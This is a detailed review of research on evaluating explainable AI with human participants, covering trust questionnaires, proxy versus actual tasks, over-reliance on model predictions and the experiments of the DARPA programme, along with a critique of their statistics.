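The team expected explanations to raise both measures, but neither was significantly higher than when people saw the prediction alone. People who saw the heatmap agreed with the assistant significantly less than every other group did. They also gave significantly lower estimates of its accuracy than people who saw the charts.

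Mohseni and colleagues consider this drop in trust appropriate. They argue that the heatmap helped people avoid trusting the assistant too much by revealing that it judged stories by keywords. The figures don't support this well, because the assistant was right 75% of the time in every version and every group underestimated its accuracy on average, the heatmap group by the most. Their 2021 abstract is more careful, describing people as adjusting their trust to their "perceptions of model limitations", where the 2020 version referred to the limitations themselves.

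Another weakness of the agreement figures is that a decision counted as agreement only if the participant had opened the prediction. People with the heatmap used the assistant less than people with both explanations, so some of the 19-point gap may come from people who never looked at the prediction rather than people who looked and rejected it.

A trust rating also depends on when researchers ask for it. In *Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020), 160 people used the same assistant and estimated its accuracy three times. The estimates rose and then fell for 36.3% of them, rose steadily for 23.6% and fell steadily for 21.0%. The paper describes the largest group as overtrusting at first and then correcting themselves. But a rise followed by a fall doesn't show overtrust, since even the highest estimate could have been below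 the assistant's real accuracy.

### Where the measures agreed

The heatmap ranked last on guessing accuracy, reported trust and agreement. The researchers compared truthfulness only among people with no assistant, the prediction alone, or both explanations, so the study doesn't show whether the heatmap led people to share more false stories.

The measures were also related across individuals, though not strongly. Estimated accuracy correlated with agreement (r = 0.48), so each accounted for about 23% of the variation in the other. People who were better at guessing the assistant's output also tended to share more true stories (r = 0.31). Mohseni and colleagues suggest that these people had better mental models and could avoid the assistant's mistakes. But someone who was just good at judging news would also do well on both measures, because the assistant was usually right.

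### Choosing measures for each round and deciding when to stop

A team can use a mock-up and a handful of participants to check whether people understand an explanation, but testing truthfulness requires a working algorithm and many more people. In the news study, individual scores typically differed from the group average by about 11 percentage points. With five people per version, chance would often produce a 7-point difference between two versions, which is as large as the gain the researchers found with about 40 people. A team that judged its mock-ups by task performance would therefore mostly be responding to chance differences.

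In their framework, Mohseni and colleagues advise teams to set requirements at the start and compare each round's results with them to decide whether to continue. This works best when the requirements are specific. The news team expected trust to rise, and when it fell, the team interpreted the fall as a success. If the team had required people's estimates to come within five points of the assistant's real accuracy, every version would clearly have failed. The team would also have known to keep working if it had required explanations to make shared stories more truthful than predictions alone did.

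### Risks of designing in rounds

Mohseni and colleagues warn against testing outcomes on people while the algorithm is still changing, because the results may describe a system that no longer exists. Their own project shows that testing too early is hard to avoid. The team discovered only after a round of outcome testing that its training data had unequal numbers of true and fake stories. This imbalance made the model more confident when it predicted that a story was fake. Correcting such a bias changes the predictions and the explanations, so the team would have to test them again.

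Repeated feedback can also lead a team towards explanations that people like but that describe the system less accurately. The news team made its heatmap easier to read but less complete by hiding words with low scores. People can't tell from the screen what a designer has left out, so the team has to compare the simplified explanation with the model.

Early rounds of testing can change the test as well as the design. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) first tried out a fact-checking assistant on five people who said their thoughts aloud, which can itself affect how people work. Participants originally had to decide whether a claim was true, but in the first three sessions they often read the source documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research" and added a five-minute limit. People then paid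 more attention to the AI.

In the main study, 208 people used the revised version. Those who saw written explanations rated them 3.8 or 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.3 for a bare restatement of the prediction, but they accepted the AI's predictions about as often. The revision suited the researchers' question about explanations, but it moved the study from the actual task towards a proxy task. People had shown that they could often do without the AI when they had the documents in front of them and no time limit, and the revision removed those conditions.

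Reusing participants is also a problem, because someone who has already tried three mock-ups may understand the fourth through practice, which the team could mistake for a better design. Varying the order of the mock-ups helps within a single study, but the final test needs new participants. Mohseni and colleagues let each person take part only once, and Warren and colleagues excluded anyone who had been in their earlier related studies.

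## The DARPA programme and its questionnaires

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its evaluation plan combined satisfaction ratings, comprehension tests, task performance and trust, and later researchers adopted much of that plan along with its questionnaires.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how eleven teams built AI systems that gave explanations, with two kinds of user in mind: an intelligence analyst who decides which of an AI's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who decides which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Another team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and developed the measures. The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent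 evaluator, turned those measures into a template for the eleven teams' experiments.

In the template's four conditions, participants used the new system with full, partial or no explanations, or a conventional AI that gave none. Including a conventional AI matters because a model built to be explainable may be less accurate, and a team needs to know whether the explanations are worth the lost accuracy. The template had no group working without an AI.

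### From explanation to appropriate trust

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out the psychology team's model of how explanations help people. An analyst first receives some instruction and forms a rough mental model of the system. As she works, she sees explanations of its recommendations. If they are good and she finds them satisfying, they improve her mental model, and she learns which cases the AI handles well. She then performs better with the AI, and her trust becomes appropriate, meaning she trusts it on some kinds of case and mistrusts it on others.

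Each step has its own measure, so researchers can see where the process fails. For example, if analysts do well on a comprehension test but don't get better at their job, clearer explanations are unlikely to help. The analysts may understand the system but know too little about the subject to catch its errors.

Hoffman and colleagues present these steps as hypotheses and cite evidence that they do not always hold. In one earlier study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and partly wrong understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend testing comprehension in more than one way. When people predict the AI's output, they should also say how confident they are and give their reasons.

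They allow later studies to measure performance alone if good mental models and good performance are correlated in a group of 10 to 12 people. With only 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a correlation as weak as the 0.28 in the EluciDebug experiment would usually go undetected.

### Three questionnaires

| | Goodness checklist | Satisfaction scale | Trust scale |
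|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Researchers who did not build the system | Users | Users |
| When | Before any user sees the explanation | After working with the system | After considerable experience with the system |
| Format | Seven yes-or-no statements | Eight statements, rated from 1 to 5 | Eight statements, rated from 1 to 5 |
| Sample item | The explanation is "sufficiently complete" | "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the tool" | "I am wary of the tool" |

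The checklist and the satisfaction scale cover nearly the same qualities, including detail, completeness and usefulness. Hoffman and colleagues kept them separate because an explanation that looks good to a researcher may not suit a user with a particular goal. They define satisfaction as how well users *feel* they understand the system.

To check the satisfaction scale, the researchers asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the researchers dropped it. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The final scale has a maximum of 40 points, so the volunteers must have used a different version or scoring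 method.

One of the bad explanations describes hurricane forecasting as looking up the paths of earlier hurricanes. It is short and easy to follow, so a reader who knows no meteorology could well find it satisfying. The scale cannot identify explanations that are clear but wrong.

The trust scale had even less evidence to support it. Hoffman and colleagues took most of its items from older questionnaires and argued that it must be reliable because those questionnaires were. They later published a journal version of their work as *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023).

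### What the programme found

Turek (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation for DARPA, reports that the programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants. Around 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The main findings were:

- People preferred AI systems that gave explanations to systems that gave only decisions.
- Explanations improved task performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need the help.
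- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.
- Measurements could change over time.

The presentation gives no effect sizes for these findings, and some other experiments do not fit the third finding. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted words in hotel reviews, people accepted more of the AI's correct advice but were no better at rejecting its wrong advice. The effect may depend on whether an explanation contains any sign of the error. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on one of the eleven systems, concluded that explanations need to be highly tailored to their scenario.

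A study of chest images shows why the programme needed several measures. Researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an AI's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar images. According to Turek, the radiologists could predict the AI's answer better than they could identify the condition. Measuring only forward simulation would have made the explanations look successful, even though patients depend on radiologists making the correct diagnosis.

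### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how strongly the answers to different items go together. When the items vary about equally, it is

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Researchers commonly regard values above 0.8 as good.

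A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. For example, a 12-item questionnaire might have five items about one attitude and seven about another, with correlations of 0.7 between items about the same attitude and 0.3 between items about different attitudes. The average correlation is then 0.49, which gives an alpha of 0.92, a score that looks excellent even though the questionnaire mixes two attitudes.

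To check a questionnaire's validity, researchers ask experts whether the items cover the subject, and test whether scores correlate with related measures and predict later behaviour. They can also show people a good system and a bad one and see whether the scores differ.

### Separate scores for trust and distrust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote this field's most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000 for automated machines. It has five negative statements, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven positive ones, such as "I can trust the system". People rate each from 1 to 7. Its designers treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so researchers often reverse the ratings of the negative statements and average all 12.

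Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this practice on 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the systems worked well and the other failed. In the failures, the car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian, or the chatbot gave absurd answers, such as that the sky is brown. The researchers then compared how well participants' answers fit a single attitude and how well they fit separate attitudes of trust and distrust.

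| Measure of fit | Acceptable value | One score | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI (higher is better) | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

A single score missed the target on all three measures of fit. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted much better but still missed the target on one measure. The two scores correlated at −.70, so each accounted for about half of the variation in the other. Their alphas were .94 and .88.

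Separate scores for positive and negative items can keep information that an average loses. A user with no opinion might rate every statement 1, while a user with mixed experiences might rate every statement 6. After reversing the negative items, their averages are 3.5 and 4.3, both close to the midpoint of 4. The second user may have learned that the AI was good at some tasks and dangerous at others.

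The evidence that trust and distrust are different attitudes is weaker. In the Jian scale, every distrust item is negative and every trust item is positive, so the items might form two groups because of their wording. Scharowski and colleagues point out that pleasant feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, whereas the correlations would be equal in size if trust and distrust were simple opposites. But the same pattern could arise if respondents tended to choose high numbers regardless of the statement. In *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a national survey in China that used another trust questionnaire, a reversed item about wariness hardly correlated with a positive item meant to measure the same thing.

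*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) also found that the Jian items formed two groups, in a study of 270 people who read descriptions of AI systems. The 12 items together still had an alpha of .94. The statement "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both groups. This raises a doubt about the DARPA programme's trust scale, because Hoffman and colleagues chose that statement specifically to borrow for it.

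### Why a higher score is not a better result

The DARPA trust scale includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Someone who understands that an AI is right 73% of the time should disagree strongly. The best-informed users of any fallible system will therefore score low on this item.

Scharowski and colleagues argue that distrust of an untrustworthy system is a good outcome, and cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measured distrust. A better test of an explanation would include both a good AI and a bad one. Suppose that without explanations, people rate their trust in the good AI at 5.0 and in the bad one at 4.5. If explanations raise both ratings by half a point, average trust rises but people are no better at telling the systems apart.

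Another approach is to compare ratings with the AI's actual performance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this with 418 people in the UK, who each judged an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. The AI gave scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the reliability of its prediction, along with a heatmap. For each case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

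Only one introduction to the AI, a warning about its limitations, reliably affected how closely the ratings for individual cases matched its performance. The warning showed that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's answer. The match did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the true diagnoses.

Ventura and colleagues also used newer questionnaires. The Trust in AI Scale has separate parts for qualities such as ability, integrity and transparency, and the Trust of Automated Systems Test separates how well people think they understand a system from how well they think it performs. These distinctions are useful only if people make them, and in the ratings of individual cases, participants hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. Trust ratings can also depend on the task. In an experiment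 on judging the fat content of meals, the ratings reversed between a proxy task and the actual task.

### Placebo explanations

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people's ratings distinguish informative explanations from placebos. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends partly on how long the person will live.

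Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group of 63 received no explanations. Another received placebo explanations, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The third received what the researchers call actionable explanations, which gave new information about how to decide, for example that the same person would live a long time and should therefore wait for higher payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help and earned a bonus for accuracy.

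| Group | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Placebo explanation | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.52 |

People who had seen actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had seen placebos. Their errors were not significantly smaller than those of people who had seen no explanations (p = .073), but they earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so it did not reflect differences between errors larger than that.

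Satisfaction with the AI agent was practically the same for placebo and actionable explanations. The researchers could rule out a difference larger than their chosen margin of half a point on a seven-point scale. However, two of their three satisfaction statements were about enjoying the agent or working with it. People can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing, so this result does not show that the DARPA satisfaction scale, which covers detail and usefulness, would also have failed to distinguish the two kinds of explanation. Participants rated actionable explanations somewhat higher for helping them understand, but the study could not establish whether these ratings really differed or were practically the same.

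Shymanski and colleagues did not measure trust, but they describe an earlier experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations raised trust in a recommender of healthy choices as much as real ones did. They also cite an image classification study in which people's confidence did depend on whether the heatmaps were meaningful. People may find it easier to notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a picture than that a fluent sentence explains nothing.

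### Reported trust and reliance

In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office. They judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI whose predictions were wrong for four of the students. People in the one-step workflow saw each prediction immediately, while those in the two-step workflow gave their own answer before seeing it. About half of each group also saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. Afterwards, everyone completed a trust questionnaire.

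Reported trust correlated at .25 with the share of predictions people followed, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. In the two-step workflow, trust correlated just as weakly with how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it.

Unreliable measurement could explain part of this, because it reduces correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

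If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9, and 15 decisions measured a person's general tendency to follow the AI with a reliability of only 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.25 ÷ √0.45, or 0.37. That is still far too low for the questionnaire and the decisions to be measuring the same thing.

One reason for the gap is that someone who judges students as the AI does will follow most of its predictions, whatever they think of it. Participants who said they knew more about the subject also reported more trust, but they did not follow the AI more often.

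The workflow affected the two measures differently. Trust ratings, out of 5, were:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step workflow | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step workflow | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Explanations were associated with lower trust when people used the one-step workflow and higher trust when they used the two-step workflow, a statistically significant reversal. Studies that tested only one workflow could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, depending on which one they tested. But explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong.

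People in the two-step workflow followed the AI's wrong predictions significantly more often. This contradicts an earlier experiment, in which asking for a first answer reduced over-reliance, and Schemmer and colleagues' suspicion that people cling to an answer once they have given it. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The result is based on only four wrong predictions. The researchers chose these at random and generated explanations to fit whatever the AI predicted, so participants had little chance of using the explanations to spot a mistake.

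### Why researchers still ask about trust

A system can help people only if they are willing to use it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most direct test of an explainable system may be how easily its intended users adopt it. They cite the developers of early medical AI systems, who began to add explanations after finding that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. Spillner and colleagues recommend measuring reported trust when acceptance matters and reliance when the aim is good decisions.

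McGrath and colleagues provide some evidence that trust ratings help predict adoption. Their participants read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that recommended phone plans or a medical diagnosis app, and said whether they would follow its recommendations. The researchers first predicted these intentions from people's age, gender, education, general tendency to trust and whether the description showed the AI performing well. Adding the trust score raised the share of variation explained from 35% to 77% for the car, from 42% to 73% for the assistant and from 64% to 88% for the medical app.

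These figures probably overstate how well trust predicts use. Participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, and "I can trust the system" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation." None of the participants used the systems. Adoption is also a poor guide to an explanation's quality, because many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations, as Hoffman and colleagues warn.

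Surveys would be more informative if researchers repeated them while people used a real system. McGrath and colleagues shortened the Jian scale from 12 items to three for repeated use, because answering all 12 can disrupt people's work. A company could then compare employees' ratings in the first weeks with records of who was still using the system months later.

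## Predicting apartment prices with a transparent model

Highlighted words and heatmaps show only part of how an AI reaches an output. If a model is simple enough, a designer can show people the whole calculation, hoping they will follow the model when it is right and catch its mistakes when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) used four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether this works. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model.

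### One prediction, four presentations

The models were linear regressions, which multiply each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and add up the results. The smaller one used two facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger model kept these three numbers and added terms for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. Each model accounted for 82% of the variation in prices.

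In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split into five groups of about 250. Two groups saw the two-feature model, either with its numbers visible or as a black box, and two saw the eight-feature model in the same two ways. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded figure. For those apartments, the four groups with a model got the same advice and differed only in which model they had and whether they could see its numbers.

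Participants first practised on 10 apartments and learned the real price of each. They then judged 12 new ones without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict (the proxy task), saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves (the actual task).

The last two apartments were meant to make the models overestimate the price, because both models gave bathrooms a lot of weight. Apartment 11 had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at about $1.2 million and the eight-feature model at about $1.1 million. The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at $1.5 million.

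### What preregistration adds

The researchers preregistered each experiment, which means that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. This matters because a large experiment allows many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons where no real differences exist, the probability of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold is

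1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

With a preregistered plan, readers can tell which comparisons the researchers chose in advance and which they noticed afterwards.

For the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people who saw the visible two-feature model would guess its output best, and would follow it more closely on ordinary apartments than people with the hidden eight-feature model. For the two traps, they registered only the prediction that the groups would differ, although they expected visibility to help. Visibility hurt instead, and they registered that result as a prediction for the second experiment.

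### Three distances

The three main outcomes are all differences in dollars, ignoring the sign:

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate|

prediction error = |actual price − person's own estimate|

One of the test apartments had one bathroom and 1,240 square feet. The two-feature formula gives $1,330,000, which participants saw as $1.3 million, but the apartment had sold for $999,000. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million, sees that it predicts $1.3 million, and then estimates the price herself at $1.1 million. Her simulation error is $100,000, her deviation is $200,000 and her prediction error is $101,000. If she had copied the model, her prediction error would have been $301,000.

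Deviation is therefore an ambiguous measure of reliance. The researchers treated low deviation on the ten ordinary apartments as desirable because the model was usually closer to the truth than people were. Copying its displayed predictions would have given an average error of about $165,000, half that of people working alone. But the model was better only on average, and in the example above the participant was right to deviate. Low deviation on ordinary apartments shows that people are generally willing to follow the model, while the traps test whether they stop following it when they should.

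### Better guesses, but no better estimates

These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment:

| Group | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Visible, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Hidden, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Hidden, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
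| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the visible two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its output. The formula was on the screen, so anyone who did the arithmetic could have been almost exactly right. Their average error was $132,000, which suggests that many estimated by eye. As with the word sheet in the EluciDebug test, the score partly reflects how well people read an explanation in front of them. A small pilot study gives better evidence that people learned the formula. Participants estimated each new apartment's price before the model appeared, and those who had seen the visible two-feature model on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to its predictions than the other groups did.

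People who could see inside the eight-feature model guessed its output less accurately than people who could not see inside a model at all.

The advantage in guessing did not carry over to the estimates. Deviation was $155,000 with the visible two-feature model and $151,000 with the hidden eight-feature model, which is not a significant difference. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about $6,000, so the data are compatible with the visible model reducing deviation by up to roughly $8,000 or increasing it by up to roughly $16,000. These amounts are small for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average, so the experiment was large enough for the result to be informative.

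On ordinary apartments, having a model's advice reduced people's prediction error by about $94,000, but seeing how the model worked did not reduce it further.

Participants also rated their confidence in each prediction. In an analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, participants were more confident with the visible two-feature model than with the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, even though they followed the two models equally closely. The difference did not recur in the second experiment, so it may have been due to chance.

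### Missing the model's mistakes

For apartment 12, people with the visible two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's $1.5 million. The averages in the other three groups with a model ranged from $1.25 million to $1.38 million. Overall, people with a visible model deviated significantly less from the model's inflated price than people with a hidden one (p = 0.003).

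For apartment 11, which had a real price, people without a model were the most accurate, and those with a visible model were less accurate than those with a hidden one. Deviation on this apartment did not differ significantly between the groups. These results are hard to reconcile, because when an estimate lies between the real price and the model's, moving it closer to one moves it away from the other by the same amount. A clear difference in prediction error should therefore also appear in deviation. Apartment 12 gives clearer evidence on deviation, although nobody can know exactly what it would have sold for.

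The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were nearly the same. Simulation error was $12,000 with the visible two-feature model and between $20,000 and $26,000 in the other groups. For apartment 12, which the model now priced at $150,000, people with the visible two-feature model gave an average price of $146,000. This confirmed the prediction that visibility would have a harmful effect on people's estimates for this apartment.

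This is hard to reconcile with the DARPA programme's finding that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, because here the explanation contained a sign of the error. The visible formula showed that three bathrooms had added $1,050,000 to the model's price for a small one-bedroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the visible numbers to work out which apartments the model would misprice, so a transparent model can evidently help someone looking for faults, even if it does not help someone pricing one apartment after another.

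### Asking for an estimate first

The third experiment also measured the weight of advice, because deviation does not show whether a person moved towards the model or agreed with it from the start. One thousand new participants estimated all 12 prices before they heard of any model, then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers analysed the responses of 999 participants.

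In the preregistered comparison, the weight participants gave the predictions again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model (0.64) and the hidden eight-feature one (0.60). A fifth group saw the hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them a weight of 0.61, so the label made no detectable difference.

The results in the appendix are less consistent. When the researchers pooled the two model sizes, visibility significantly raised the weight of advice (p = 0.001) and slightly reduced deviation. In the first experiment, the same pooled comparison showed that people with visible models deviated slightly more (p = 0.016). Neither comparison was the preregistered test of following, and the differences in deviation were around $12,000. Still, it is too strong to say that visibility has no effect on reliance, since it had a small effect whose direction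 changed with the procedure.

In the third experiment, visibility no longer made the traps harder to spot. The researchers had two possible explanations:

- **Information overload:** the numbers on the screen drew attention away from the apartment. People in the third experiment had already studied each apartment before the model appeared, so they were more likely to notice the extra bathrooms.
- **Anchoring:** people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's output still on the screen. People who could simulate the model well had a high number in front of them when it overpriced an apartment. In the third experiment, they saw their own first estimate instead.

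### Testing information overload

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, so that nobody had a guess to anchor on. It used only the two-feature model, which was visible to some of the 800 new participants and hidden from the others. Half of each group also saw a warning in red above the unusual apartments, with a request to take their odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms into account. One of these was the old apartment 12. The other had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.1 million.

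| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Visible model, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden model, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible model, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden model, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people with the visible model again stayed significantly closer to the inflated predictions, by about $110,000 per apartment. They had made no guess, so anchoring on one cannot explain this. With the warning, estimates fell in both groups and the visible model no longer had a significant effect.

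Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the results support information overload. They also note that in the first two experiments, participants given the visible eight-feature model, who saw the most numbers, did worst on all three measures for ordinary apartments. They looked for this pattern only after the fourth experiment, and the differences in prediction error were small, at most about 1% of the average price in the first experiment.

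Explanations other than information overload remain possible. The two-feature formula requires only two multiplications and a subtraction, yet participants who saw it came closest to the model's price for apartment 12. If overload were the only cause, the eight-feature formula should have had a larger effect. A short formula may persuade people because they can follow every step, and they may stop questioning a price once it seems justified. A warning to reconsider would counteract persuasion as well as overload. The warning also did not clearly remove the effect for the smaller apartment, where a gap of about $50,000 remained. The experiments did not record where participants looked or what they were thinking, so the evidence that a visible formula could hide a gross error is stronger than the evidence for why.

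The researchers suggest that designers could train a second model to flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, or hide a model's workings until users ask for them. They directly tested only a warning about unusual cases, which they wrote knowing which apartments were unusual. A real system would have to detect such cases itself and would miss some. Support for asking for an estimate first is mixed, since it increased over-reliance in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues.

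### Online participants and linear models

All the participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with approval ratings above 97%. They received a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for working out the formula or studying an odd floor plan. Random assignment makes the comparisons between groups fair, but the effects might differ in size among people with more at stake. An estate agent might notice that three bathrooms is odd for a tiny apartment, whatever the screen showed. But the sample is a reasonable match for ordinary buyers and sellers, who do consult automated valuations. The sessions were also short, and someone who used the same model for months might learn that it overvalues bathrooms.

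The particular models used could also have affected the results. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it didn't use, and may have thought it too crude to follow closely. The eight-feature model lowered its predicted price for each additional room. This makes statistical sense because rooms and bedrooms overlap, but it could look like a mistake.

With a linear model, the researchers could change how the model was presented without changing its predictions, which would be difficult with a neural network. We can learn something about more complex systems from the groups with hidden models, because those participants could not know how simple the model was. The results for visible models are harder to extend. A large neural network has too many parameters to show on a screen, so its designers have to show a summary. That summary may be easier to understand than eight coefficients,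 but it may also leave out a fault that the user needs to see.

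## Judging the fat content of meals

In most of the apartment experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction just before they estimated the price, so the proxy task may have influenced how they did the actual one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave the two tasks to different groups. One group predicted what an AI would say about the fat content of meals, and the other judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. Both groups saw the same two types of explanation, but they differed in which type they trusted more.

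### The two tasks

Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the AI had to decide whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers scripted its answers instead of training a model, which let them control its mistakes. It was wrong about six meals, three in each half of the session.

One type of explanation showed four photographs of other plates the AI considered similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either could expose a mistake to someone who compared it with the plate. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and in another it listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. Each participant saw one type of explanation for 12 meals and the other type for another 12, and the researchers varied the order.

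In the proxy task, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content of the meal, then predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, 102 people answered the question themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI. Everyone in the two tasks except those 18 rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5. All participants were adults in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

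### Trust reversed between the tasks

| | Similar meals | Recognised ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Participants who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| **Actual task** | | |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
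| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |

The paper tests the two differences in trust separately, and both are statistically significant. Its figures imply that the difference changes by 0.39 points from one task to the other, with a standard error of about 0.12, so the reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance.

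In the actual task, people placed more trust in explanations that listed ingredients than in those that showed similar meals, although the ingredient lists left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. They followed the AI's wrong recommendations 52% of the time with ingredient lists and 37% with similar meals. When the AI was right, the two types did not differ significantly.

A designer who relied on trust ratings from the actual task would therefore have chosen the ingredient lists, which led to more over-reliance. Prediction accuracy in the proxy task would have given the designer no reason to choose either type. Trust ratings from the proxy task would have led the designer to choose similar meals, which happened to be better for catching errors.

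Explanations also seemed to improve performance overall. People without the AI answered 46% of the questions correctly, no better than chance. Those who saw only the AI's recommendations scored 68%, and those who also saw explanations scored 74%. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 75%, so people using the AI did no better than the AI alone.

Still, people who saw explanations used some judgment about when to follow the AI. Based on the accuracy figures, they followed about 71% of its recommendations, and they were right more often than the 60% expected from following 71% at random. The paper reports accuracy on the AI's mistakes only for people who saw explanations, so it's unclear whether either type of explanation helped people catch more mistakes than the recommendation alone.

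### Attention and effort

Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by how much effort people are willing to make. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanations and favoured the type that was easier to use. They rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding, and 61% said the lists required more thinking. In the actual task, people could ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that people did this more often with ingredient lists to avoid the effort of checking them. They also suggest that a more demanding explanation may have made the AI seem more competent.

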